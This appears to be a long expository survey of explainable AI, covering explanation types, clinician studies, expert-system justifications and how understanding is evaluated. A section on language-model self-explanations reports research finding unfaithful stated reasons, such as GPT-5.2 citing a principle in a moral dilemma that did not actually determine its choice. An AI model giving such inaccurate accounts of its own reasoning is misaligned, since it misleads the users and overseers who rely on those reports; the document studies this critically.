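Disjunctive normal form joins conditions with ∧ ("and") into conjunctions, then joins the conjunctions with ∨ ("or"). A program can produce How To answers, Why Not answers and rule traces from this one structure. Laksa showed each conjunction as a list and put the alternatives in separate tabs.

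Any combination of yes-or-no conditions can be written in this form, but the result may be long. A model that outputs 1 when an odd number of ten features are on needs 512 alternatives with ten conditions each. Laksa's explanations were far shorter but still too long for many people. When Lim and Dey tested it with 12 participants, the availability explanations contained up to nine reasons. One participant suggested a limit of three or four, and for motion and sound, most people paid attention to only one to three features.

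### Three goals

Lim and colleagues apply the framework to three goals, which come mainly from Miller's account of why people seek explanations.

| Goal | How the user reasons | Types that help |
|---|---|---|
| Find and filter causes | Looks for surprising values, follows the evidence or rules to the output, or contrasts fact and foil | Inputs, Why, Why Not |
| Generalize and learn | Reasons by induction from probabilities, or by analogy from cases | Certainty, When |
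| Predict and control | Deduces outputs from rules, works out what to change, or tries out new inputs | How To, What If |

A Why explanation narrows the search for causes more than an Inputs explanation does, and a Why Not explanation narrows it further. Lim and colleagues also mention TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues that widens the search instead. The user specifies a concept that isn't among the model's features, such as stripes in a photograph, and the program tests whether that concept influences the output.

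The second row is less convincing, because the woman on the bike would learn little about how the device works from being told that a prediction is 95% certain or that exercise is rare in general. She would learn much more from the full rules. Lim and colleagues put those under prediction and control, although they also say that rule boundaries help people generalize. The Outputs type is missing from all three rows, even though knowing a system's possible answers is surely part of learning what it does.

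Prediction and control would be better treated as separate goals. Users can anticipate a model's output by adding up the bars in a feature attribution chart, but they need to know the thresholds at which the output changes if they want to control it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover using explanations to show that a decision was good, or treating explanation as a conversation between people. They also doubt that much of it applies to models that work like sensors, such as those that count objects in a photograph, because people using these models may only want to find faults.

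### Four biases and their remedies

People also reason badly, and Wang and colleagues want explanations to compensate for it. They use the common distinction between fast, intuitive thinking, which relies on mental shortcuts, and slow, analytical thinking. Doctors need both, but shortcuts can lead to a wrong diagnosis. From a review of decision-making in intensive care by Lighthall and a colleague, they took four biases that they thought an explanation could reduce. (They note that there are more than 50 known heuristics.)

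| Bias | The mistake | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Deciding that a patient has a disease because she resembles other patients who had it, without checking whether another disease fits better | Show a typical patient for each diagnosis, with the similarities and differences |
| Availability | Overestimating how common a memorable disease is | Show the prior probability of each diagnosis |
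| Anchoring | Fixing on an early idea | Show attributions for several diagnoses, and show what would change the prediction |
| Confirmation | Looking only for evidence that supports one's hypothesis | Show the findings before the predicted diagnosis, along with the priors |

To counter anchoring, a display can show how each finding affects rival diagnoses as well as the leading one. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and takes the patient's low blood pressure as support. The display shows that low blood pressure adds 1.2 to the log-odds of both sepsis and heart failure. It raises the odds of both by the same factor, so it gives her no reason to prefer sepsis. A high temperature does favor sepsis, because it adds 0.9 to the log-odds of sepsis and subtracts 0.2 from those of heart failure. She would have missed this difference between the two findings if the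 display had explained only sepsis.

Wang and colleagues add the premortem, an exercise devised by Gary Klein in which people assume their decision turned out to be wrong and explain why. Counterfactual rules can help by showing which findings would have led the model to another diagnosis. The doctor can also vary the inputs slightly to see whether the prediction is stable.

To counter confirmation bias, Wang and colleagues reverse a common design, in which the screen first shows the prediction and its certainty and gives details on request. They cite research by Patel and colleagues in which expert doctors tended to reason forward from findings to a diagnosis, while novices started with a diagnosis and looked for findings to match. A screen that opens with the model's diagnosis encourages users to reason as the novices did. But Wang and colleagues also want to show attributions with the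 findings, and an attribution is always for or against some output. A row of bars in favour of sepsis would reveal the diagnosis that the design is meant to hold back. Showing the values of the findings without attributions would avoid this.

The remedies can also work against each other. Wang and colleagues define anchoring as a skewed perception caused by a number somebody has supplied, and a prior probability is such a number. The prior also comes from the training data, so it will be wrong for a hospital with a different mix of patients. Wang and colleagues took most of their advice from training for doctors and suggested that software could serve as a "crutch" for following it. That is reasonable, but they did not measure whether any of these displays reduces the bias it targets.

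Having the right information available does not guarantee that users will understand what a system did. One of Lim and Dey's participants had to find out why Laksa had listed a friend as available when the friend was in a meeting. He decided that the friend must be busy only because the friend was at the office, and kept looking for clues to support this. Although he could ask nearly all the questions Laksa offered, he still needed the experimenter's help.

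### The intensive care tool

To try out the framework, Wang and colleagues built a tool that suggests diagnoses, such as shock or a heart attack, for intensive care patients. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, using XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The model received 17 vital signs from a patient's first 24 hours. For each sign, it used seven statistics over seven time windows, for a total of 833 features. Because that was too many to read in a bar chart, most explanations were grouped by vital sign. The tool used SHAP for attributions and LORE for counterfactual rules.

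Fourteen clinicians from one hospital department each spent about 30 minutes with the tool. They were aged 24 to 29 and had an average of 2.1 months of experience in intensive care. Each diagnosed one or two real cases from the data while thinking aloud, using as much of the tool as they liked.

Some of the results fitted the framework. Most of the clinicians did not want to see the model's diagnosis until they had formed their own, because they did not yet trust its accuracy and knew it might bias them. Many did not want to see attributions at that stage either, which supports showing the values alone. One clinician saw that the model was accurate on his first case, began his second with the predicted risks, and reached the wrong diagnoses. This illustrates the danger of bias, though the second case may simply have been harder.

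Other reactions were unexpected:

- Clinicians had no use for an overall similarity score between their patient and past ones, because they did not trust its basis. They preferred to compare the vital signs themselves, and some wanted past patients with similar symptoms even if the diagnosis was different.
- One found it contradictory that the two blood pressure readings, systolic and diastolic, had opposite attributions for a heart attack. Doctors think of the two together, but the chart presented them as independent pieces of evidence.
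- Several wanted information that the model had never received, such as notes from the physical examination and heart tracings. One said that she could not diagnose a patient from vital signs alone and so would not really trust the tool.
- General prevalence was too broad for them. They wanted to know how common a diagnosis was among patients like theirs.
- One valued counterfactuals even though nobody can change a patient's history, because they helped her rank the possible diagnoses.

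The last of these does not fit neatly with the table of goals, where counterfactual How To explanations serve prediction and control, because the clinician used one to choose between hypotheses. In response, Wang and colleagues recommended that designers support the whole process of generating and testing hypotheses, in addition to providing counterfactuals.

A study like this is good at uncovering problems, since even one confused doctor shows that a chart can be confusing, but it can't show that the tool improves diagnosis. No clinicians worked on the same cases without explanations or with explanations chosen out of habit, and Wang and colleagues reported no overall rate of correct diagnoses. The researchers also sometimes prompted people to consider particular features, so using a feature is weak evidence that people wanted it. Testing the remedy for confirmation bias would require randomly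 assigning doctors to see either the findings or the prediction first. Testing the framework itself would require comparing explanations chosen using it with those chosen by competent designers who didn't know about it.

### Ventilator settings

In 2026, Jung took the opposite approach and began with what users said they wanted. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* describes an interface for software that recommends ventilator settings for intensive care patients. Clinicians had already seen sketches of 17 kinds of explanation, and their preferences determined which five went into the design.

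The main screen showed how certain the system was and warned of unusual input values. A second screen gave the available inputs, the importance of each one, and simplified rules that approximated how the system had reached its recommendation. Four doctors and four nurses from a German university hospital discussed the design in separate groups. The screens were mock-ups with invented data and had no working model behind them.

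Both groups liked the main screen, which showed certainty immediately. Wang and colleagues advise against that order, and the groups' liking for it doesn't show whether it would bias them. For the inputs, the doctors chose the most detailed version, with values and times, while the nurses chose the shortest. Both groups understood the importance scores, but the nurses doubted that they would use them at work. One doctor raised a fair question about any attribution: "Which consequences should be drawn?"

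The rules came in two versions, an "if-then" sentence and a decision tree with the relevant path in blue. The doctors preferred the sentence. Three of the four found the rules easy to understand, and the fourth gave no answer, but all four considered them unsuitable for clinical work. They worried that the rules made the system look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced colleagues might learn unvalidated medical rules. One called the effect "false security". After these objections, Jung did not show the rules to the nurses.

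This is a serious problem for choosing explanations by the user's reasoning alone. Lim and colleagues favour rules for prediction and control because people can reason deductively from them. But rules that only approximate a model can be wrong about it, so even a careful reasoner can deduce a false conclusion from them. The exercise device doesn't have this problem, since its rules are the model. A designer explaining a complex model has to check separately that the explanation is faithful to the model.

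The doctors' and nurses' different preferences may come from their jobs, as Jung suggests, or from their experience with AI. The doctors belonged to a research group that was helping to develop the system, while the nurses had never seen it. Jung also simplified the nurses' session, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Jung collected only opinions, and acknowledges that these may not match what clinicians do when making decisions.

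### Same goal, different questions

Lim and Dey's own results suggest a problem with choosing explanations by goal. In one scenario, participants were in a library when a coworker called and the phone rang loudly. Laksa had shown them as available because it had placed them at the office. All the participants had the same task, to find out what had gone wrong, but they went about it in different ways.

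| Type | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two looked at the values behind their availability | They quickly saw that the place was wrong |
| Why Not | Three asked why their place wasn't "Library" | A map showed their estimated position outside the library |
| How To | One asked when she would be "semi-available" | She saw the condition "Library" and thought that Laksa had located her correctly |
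| What If | One set the place to "Library" and the ringer to silent | Laksa gave the status she expected, which suggested that the rule worked and a reading was wrong |
| What If | One tried to check the status but forgot to change the place | The test still used "Office" |

Part of this variation comes from differences in skill. The participant who chose How To had to work through three conditions, whereas a Why Not explanation would have shown her only the one that mattered. Another participant noticed after several scenarios that Why Not gave him similar information to How To and Inputs together, for less effort. Wang and colleagues are partly describing how people should reason, so their framework doesn't have to accommodate every habit. It also allows several intelligibility types for each goal, so some variation is expected.

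The successful What If is harder to dismiss. In one step, it distinguished a faulty rule from a faulty reading, as a good test of a hypothesis should. Yet Lim and colleagues list What If under prediction and control, not under finding causes. They could add it there, as they could add counterfactuals after the clinician used them to rank diagnoses. But if they add a link whenever somebody finds a new use for a type, the table will eventually link every type to every purpose and no longer help anyone choose.

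It seems better to match explanations to the next step in the user's reasoning than to her overall goal. Someone looking for a fault might use Inputs to notice an odd value, then What If to test whether the rule works, and then Why Not to find out why the reading was wrong. Matching by step keeps the framework's main idea but makes it harder to apply, because a designer can't know in advance which step a user has reached.

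Offering every type of explanation at all times can overwhelm or tire users. One of Lim and Dey's participants said that there were too many questions and that she didn't know which was best for her purpose. Another grew tired of asking and felt that she was learning less about her friend as she got more explanations. Lim and Dey suggested starting with a much shorter explanation and letting people ask for more, as Jung's two screens do. This only helps people who ask, and Jung expects that nurses will probably never open the second screen, so any information they need has to be on the first.

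## Explaining how an output arose and justifying it

An explanation can suit the user's reasoning and describe the model exactly without giving her any reason to believe the output. Wang and colleagues did not include this kind of justification in their framework. The phrase "reasons for a prediction" can mean either what caused the model to return an output or what supports the output being right, and only the second justifies the output.

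The rule trace for the woman on the exercise bike explains the output without justifying it. The trace is completely accurate, but it does not show that she was resting. The reverse can happen with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Suppose it labels a message "Atheism" because of the header, and the message argues at length that there is no God. The argument gives readers excellent grounds for accepting the label, but it does not explain how the classifier produced it.

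Explaining how an output arose and justifying it are easy to confuse because human experts tend to do both at once. A radiologist who points to a shadow on an X-ray is usually showing both what convinced her and why the diagnosis is right. The builders of expert systems discovered that explaining how software produced an output does not necessarily justify it.

### What the rules left out

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections, kept a record of the rules it used. When it asked for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see which rules had led to the question. After it reached a conclusion, she could type HOW to see the rules behind it. Later systems explained more, and Southwick (1991) sorted their explanations into three categories in *Explaining reasoning*, using the example of a car whose engine has died.

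| Category | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The facts and rules that led to the conclusion | The engine spluttered, and a spluttering engine may have a faulty fuel filter |
| Strategic | Why the program investigated things in that order | The symptoms pointed to the fuel system, so the program checked it before the other two subsystems |
| Deep | Why the rule holds | A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor |

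Only the deep explanation gives the driver a reason to accept the rule. William Clancey discovered how much of this kind of explanation MYCIN lacked when he tried to use its rules for teaching. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under seven. A trace can show the rule and the child's age, but not the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. The experts who wrote the rule knew this, but nobody included it because the program could apply the rule without it.

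A doctor who knows that the antibiotic stains children's teeth can work out when to break the rule. If a child might die and no other antibiotic would work, she would presumably accept the stains. With the trace alone, she could only obey the program or ignore it. Southwick proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets the user act on the conclusion or refute it, and warned that some explanations make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to reject it.

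Traces also contain steps that have no bearing on whether the advice is right, because programmers add rules for bookkeeping and efficiency alongside the medical ones. Removing these steps makes the trace a less complete record of the program but more useful to the doctor.

XPLAIN, a system that William Swartout described in 1981, combined the two kinds of reasons. Swartout wrote down the facts and principles of the subject and had a program generate the advisory program from them. The generator recorded which principles had led to each part of the code, so XPLAIN could cite the principle that actually led to a step. This works only if somebody can state the principles in advance, which is usually not possible for the problems people use machine learning to solve.

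### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts instead of the logician's premises and conclusion. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains them through the questions that a sceptical listener might ask. Here they are for the hospital patient to whom a model gave a 69% chance of needing intensive care:

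| Part | What it answers | For this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | She will need intensive care |
| Data | What have you got to go on? | Her oxygen and blood pressure are low |
| Warrant | How do you get from there to the claim? | Patients with low oxygen and low blood pressure generally need intensive care |
| Backing | Why does the warrant hold? | Records of past patients, and what doctors know about organs deprived of oxygen |
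| Qualifier | How strongly does it support the claim? | Probably |
| Rebuttal | When would it not apply? | Unless the oxygen sensor has slipped off her finger |

A rule trace supplies data and warrants, and a deep explanation adds the backing. A feature attribution gives the data with a weight for each item, but the reader has to supply the warrant. The table omits strategic explanations because the order in which a program investigated things is not evidence for its conclusion.

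The backing a warrant needs depends on the subject. Toulmin's examples include warrants backed by biological classification, nationality law and statistics. A learned model has only statistical backing, which can be a serious weakness. For example, the pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The records did support that warrant, but a doctor who knew why asthma patients had done well could have added the rebuttal that it doesn't apply to a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

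In *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System*, Shankar, Tu and Musen used Toulmin's parts as a template for ATHENA DSS, a program that recommends drugs for high blood pressure. When it recommends a thiazide diuretic, the data might be that only the upper of the patient's two blood pressure readings is high. The warrant is that this condition is a compelling indication for the drug, and the backing consists of the national guideline and published trials. The rebuttal is that the recommendation fails if the program assumed an inappropriate value for something missing from the patient's record.

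Doctors differ in how much of the argument they want. Shankar and colleagues report a survey of 58 primary care professionals in which most wanted at least the rules behind a recommendation, nearly half also wanted the relevant parts of the guideline, and a third wanted references to the medical literature as well. ATHENA DSS therefore shows the data and the warrant first and puts the backing one level down.

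### Which kind changes people's minds

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) compared trace, justification and strategy explanations experimentally. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing and could see all three types of explanation. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards it the most.

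One would expect this result from Toulmin's scheme, since a person who doubts a conclusion wants support for it, not a log of the program's steps. But the experiment measured acceptance of the advice, which is good only if the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in fields like auditing, where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion would also do the most damage in those fields.

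In a larger experiment, with 260 students, the dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that justifications affected nearly everything the students reported about the system, including how easy it was to use. Since a justification doesn't make software easier to use, the students probably formed a better general impression of the system and rated it higher on every question. A similar effect may account for some of the auditors' greater acceptance.

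### Composing a justification for a learned model

A learned model contains no backing that a program could look up, so the justification has to combine what the model did with outside knowledge. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) presents a method for users who know nothing about machine learning. It picks out the important evidence, adds facts about the subject and puts the result into ordinary sentences.

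The method picks the evidence by comparing each feature's actual effect on this prediction with its expected effect, which is how much the feature usually contributes to predictions of this sort. In a model that adds up its terms, a feature's actual effect is its term. The hospital patient's terms can therefore serve as the actual effects, while the expected effects below are invented.

| Feature | Expected effect | Actual effect | What to tell the doctor |
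|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | +1.4 | +1.5 | Strong evidence, as usual |
| Blood pressure | +0.3 | +1.2 | Much stronger evidence than usual |
| Age | +0.4 | +0.4 | Nothing, since it is minor and ordinary |
| Heart rate | +1.0 | −0.3 | Usually evidence for intensive care, but slightly against it here |

A bar chart of attributions would put heart rate last, and a designer short of space would cut it. The comparison shows that it is one of the more informative facts about this patient, because a doctor would expect somebody this ill to have a racing heart. The lack of one might make her doubt the prediction or check the monitor. Biran and McKeown's selection is thus closer to how a colleague would present the case, since a colleague would mention both what is typical and what is odd.

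A program could turn the table into text such as "Her oxygen is low, as in most patients who need intensive care. Her blood pressure is a stronger sign than usual. Her heart rate does not fit the pattern." It could then add, as backing, that low blood pressure can starve the organs of blood. This is true, but the model never used it. The text would then mix statements about the model with statements about medicine, and readers couldn't tell them apart unless the designer marked them.

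Mixing explanation with justification would be risky if the added knowledge made a bad pattern look reasonable. A program that looked up asthma and found that specialists monitor it closely might present the low predicted risk as sensible. Whether the added knowledge helped would depend on the wording. Readers can see from "Asthma patients are at lower risk because they usually receive prompt treatment" that the prediction fails for patients who don't get that treatment, while "asthma patients are closely monitored" only sounds reassuring.

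Biran and McKeown tested their justifications by asking people to decide whether predictions were accurate. The justifications significantly improved those decisions and made people more satisfied. This test is more demanding than Ye and Johnson's, because justifications that only made people more likely to agree would have made them worse at spotting wrong predictions.

### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

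Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce justifications without any of this machinery. When a user asks one why it gave an answer, it can reply with a fluent paragraph. Researchers call such text a self-explanation. It may come after the answer, or it may be a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Two standards apply to this text. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, or how well it matches the reasons they would give themselves. Faithfulness, as with feature attributions, is how accurately it describes what determined the output. SHAP at least gets its numbers by running the model, whereas a language model writes its reasons the way it writes anything else, and nothing in that process compares them with the computation that led to the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers it unlikely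 that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection.

Nobody can directly inspect a large network's true reasons and compare them with its stated reasons, so researchers test whether the stated reasons help a person predict the model's other answers. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its stated reasons, and then predicts its answer to a slightly changed question. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model's stated reason for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, its answer should be sensitive to age. The reader's task is still forward simulation because she doesn't choose the change.

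Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, obtained the most favourable results. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The questions asked, for example, whether a patient had diabetes or whether an employee would soon leave. Both questions in a pair came from real data and differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as readers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

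$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If readers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, so the score is 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37% and accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points.

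Some explanations did much worse than average. Between 5% and 15%, depending on the model, were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle could justify the first choice, but it can't have been what determined it. The stated reasons revealed least about moral dilemmas, with a score of only 6% against 43% for diabetes, although people might care especially about the reasons for moral choices.

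Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did only slightly better, scoring 35.9% against 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and 35.0% against 33.2% for Gemma 3. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems fair. But the same figures imply that another model's explanations could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though that model has no access to the first model's internal process and can only say what would make the answer reasonable. These self-explanations may therefore be predictive mostly because they are good justifications and the models mostly answer for sensible reasons.

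### When people do the predicting

All the readers in that experiment were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also used 28 human volunteers. GPT-4, an older model, explained its answers to yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of the questions, first without its explanation and then with it.

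| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

People became much more confident but hardly more accurate. No group took a second look at the question without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may come from the second look itself. Even so, the result counts against the hope that stated reasons will teach users how a model behaves. The volunteers did best when the explanation named a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, an explanation drew them away from a correct guess. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

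The language models that Hong and Roth used as readers gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker one and 15 for a stronger one. They could apparently decline to guess, and part of the gain may be that they declined less often. On the questions that people also answered, model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance for a yes-or-no question. So the results from automated readers, including Mayne and colleagues' 37%, may not be a good guide to what a person would learn. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that such readers can bypass the explanation.

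Automated readers do not always benefit either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts rather than tables of patient data. It used five readers of varying strength and two Qwen models, one about fifty times the size of the other. Neither model's ordinary explanations helped the readers. After training, the models' explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones worse, because they included confident, specific claims about what would change the answer that were often wrong. One way to reconcile this with Mayne and colleagues' results is that ordinary reasons predict ordinary behaviour, but a model that makes a strange mistake has probably not made it for the reasons a sensible person would give.

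Asking a model directly for a counterfactual has had mixed results. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models could name changes that would reverse their answers, but these tended to be trivially large, and the models became unreliable when asked for small changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often named edits that changed their decisions. Guiding the models with a rationale in the prompt made their edits smaller and more plausible (closer to what people would have chosen) but less faithful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the most influential piece of evidence as fluent prose barely helped an automated reader predict the model's behavior.

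### Whether an unfaithful justification is worse than none

One could argue that people are better off without a justification that persuades them but has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Plausible reasons make careful readers less guarded than they would be with a bare answer. If a model can write equally good reasons for its wrong answers, readers lower their guard just as much when it is wrong. They also stop looking for the real cause because they think they have it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* warns of similar harm, and the warning applies to readers like Hong and Roth's volunteers, who gained a lot of confidence but very little accuracy.

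The weak step is the assumption that reasons for wrong answers look as good as reasons for right ones. If they tend to be worse, a reader can use them to sort the answers, as the people in Biran and McKeown's experiment did. (Their evidence came from the model's actual weights, so it is not a clear example of an unfaithful justification helping.)

A reader who wants to know whether an answer is right may need only reasons she can check. Suppose a model outputs "91 is not prime because it is 7 times 13." She can check the multiplication, and the proof is valid even if the model reached its answer another way.

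Doctors have long relied on grounds of this sort. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) reviews Alex London's argument that we should choose algorithms by how well they perform, not by how well we understand them. London's example is aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman answers that those doctors could still give reasons for prescribing it, such as its success with similar patients, and that other doctors could evaluate those reasons. This is a good answer to the view that a track record makes reasons unnecessary. But it also concedes most of the reply above, since these reasons are justifications that doctors could assess without knowing the mechanism.

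Scott Robbins has questioned whether checking reasons could ever be useful, arguing that if people know which considerations are acceptable, they could program them directly and do without machine learning. Buijsman thinks this is plainly false, because people can often judge a decision that they couldn't write rules for. For example, most people can tell a good driver from a bad one, but few could specify how to drive.

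Checking works less well when the grounds fall short of proof. A doctor who reads that a patient has a fever, low blood pressure and a high white cell count can confirm all three and still be misled about sepsis if the text left out four findings that count against it. To detect the omission, she would have to go through the whole record herself. Faithfulness therefore matters here even to someone who cares only about the diagnosis, because a faithful account would at least have to include whatever strongly influenced the model's output. Toulmin's qualifier and rebuttal also help, since they require the writer to say how the claim could fail. Checking also takes time, and a justification that nobody checks can encourage over-reliance.

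The reply does not help a person whose question is about the model. She may want to predict its next answer, repair it or find out whether it treated her fairly, and she can't do any of these from sound grounds for the output alone. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures would hold up as ethics however closely she checked it, but she still would not learn from it that swapping the men and the women changed the decision.

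## Testing whether people understand

Someone who read GPT-5.2's principle about active measures might feel that she understood the model, and then predict its next answer wrongly. To find out whether people understand a model, researchers have to do more than ask them. They use four main measures, shown here for the exercise device:

| Measure | What the researcher asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
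| Forward simulation | What will the device output for a temperature of 6, a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 0? | Whether she knows what would change the output |
| Counterfactual simulation | Change this wearer's readings so that the output becomes "Exercising" | Whether she knows the threshold, since an extreme change often works |
| Stated reasons | How does the device decide? | Knowledge that she can use but can't put into words |
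| Self-report | How well do you understand the device, from 1 to 7? | Whether she is right |

A person can do fairly well on the simulation tests without understanding much. With two possible outputs, guessing gets about half of the predictions right. In counterfactual simulation, she could raise the pace to 10 every time, which works for every wearer with a temperature of 5 or less, without knowing that the threshold is 3. Asking for the smallest possible change prevents this, but then somebody who knows which way to move the pace and is slightly wrong about the threshold scores no better than somebody who knows nothing.

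People's stated reasons can also misrepresent how well they understand a model. After seeing many examples, someone may predict its outputs well by intuition but describe its rule badly, while someone else may recite the rule but misapply it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined both simulation tests. They thought researchers were judging explanations largely by "you'll know it when you see it", and they distinguished three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what the task is:

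- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do their real task, or part of it. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanation.
- **Human-grounded:** people, usually not experts, do a simplified task. The simulation tests belong here, as does choosing the better of two explanations.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part. The researcher measures a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains.

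Suppose a hospital wants to add explanations to its intensive care model. It could evaluate them by counting the terms in each one, testing whether students can use them to predict the model's output, or observing whether doctors who see them send the right patients to intensive care. The first test is the easiest, but the last is the most informative, because an explanation could be short and help students predict the output without improving doctors' decisions.

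Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore wanted evidence connecting the levels. They considered a functional measure most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model it is applied to. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, from which a program could learn what makes tasks need similar explanations. They acknowledged that filling in the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

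Few researchers have tested explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms for human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run a study with people.

The true share is probably a good deal higher. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback", but not before "study", so it could have missed papers whose abstracts mentioned a "user study", a common name for this kind of research. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included an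 evaluation with users. That figure seems more believable for prominent work, but it still leaves most methods untested with users.

The existing studies are not always informative. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some studies asked participants only whether they thought the explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors.

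### The 2009 experiments

Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared intelligibility types with a human-grounded test eight years before Doshi-Velez and Kim named that category of test. *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009) describes their two experiments, with 53 and 158 participants. People saw examples of a system operating, with automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood the system.

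The second experiment compared Why, Why Not, How To and What If explanations with no explanation. Participants without explanations got 61.7% of the test right, compared with 74.2% for those given Why Not explanations and 80.0% for those given Why explanations. Why explanations cut errors by almost half, and Why Not explanations by about a third. People who had seen Why explanations also trusted the system more.

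The difference between Why and Why Not is surprising because the two are logically equivalent when a system has only two outputs. For the woman on the exercise bike, both contain the same two facts about her temperature and pace, and either statement can be derived from the other.

People can learn different amounts from equivalent explanations because some leave them more work to do. With a Why explanation, a learner can read off a rule for the output she sees. With a Why Not explanation, she has to consider an output that didn't occur, note which of its conditions failed, and reverse them to get a rule for the output that did. She has to do this in her head for every example. People tend to find negative statements harder to reason with, and a mistake could leave her with only part of the rule, such as that a low pace always means "Not exercising".

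The experiment may also have understated the value of Why Not explanations. According to Miller, people want a contrast when an output surprises them. Someone working through examples of an unfamiliar system has few expectations, so she has no alternative output in mind. The woman on the bike expected a different output, so the same explanation might be more useful to her.

In the 2009 experiment, What If and How To explanations did worse than Why and Why Not, but the design may have put them at a disadvantage. A Why explanation came with the example and participants only had to read it, but they had to choose inputs to get a What If explanation and an output to get a How To explanation. Beginners don't know which inputs are worth trying, and if they change temperature and pace together and the output switches, they can't tell which change caused it. One of Laksa's users later used What If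 to show in a single step that a rule worked and a reading was wrong, but he had a specific problem to solve. Participants in a learning experiment don't, so the result is better evidence about teaching a system to newcomers than about helping users who already have a question.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

A good score on a simulation test can come from something other than the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, identified four problems with earlier tests and designed their own to avoid them:

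- **The explanation gives away the answer.** LIME's display includes a predicted probability, so people can read off the output. Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases from the ones they had explained.
- **The examples do the teaching.** People learn from seeing inputs and outputs even without explanations. Each participant therefore made predictions after seeing plain examples, and again after seeing the same examples with explanations.
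- **Participants predict the truth instead of the model.** The income model in their study was right 83% of the time, so a person who was good at guessing incomes could score well on typical cases without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.
- **Participants skip the hard cases.** A rule that covers only a few cases looks excellent if people may decline to answer the rest. Hase and Bansal required a prediction every time.

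The study compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor (which gives rules that hold near a case), a path of small edits that ends in a different output, similar past cases, and a composite of all four. It used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether somebody earned more than \$50,000. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they made more than 2,100 predictions of the models' outputs.

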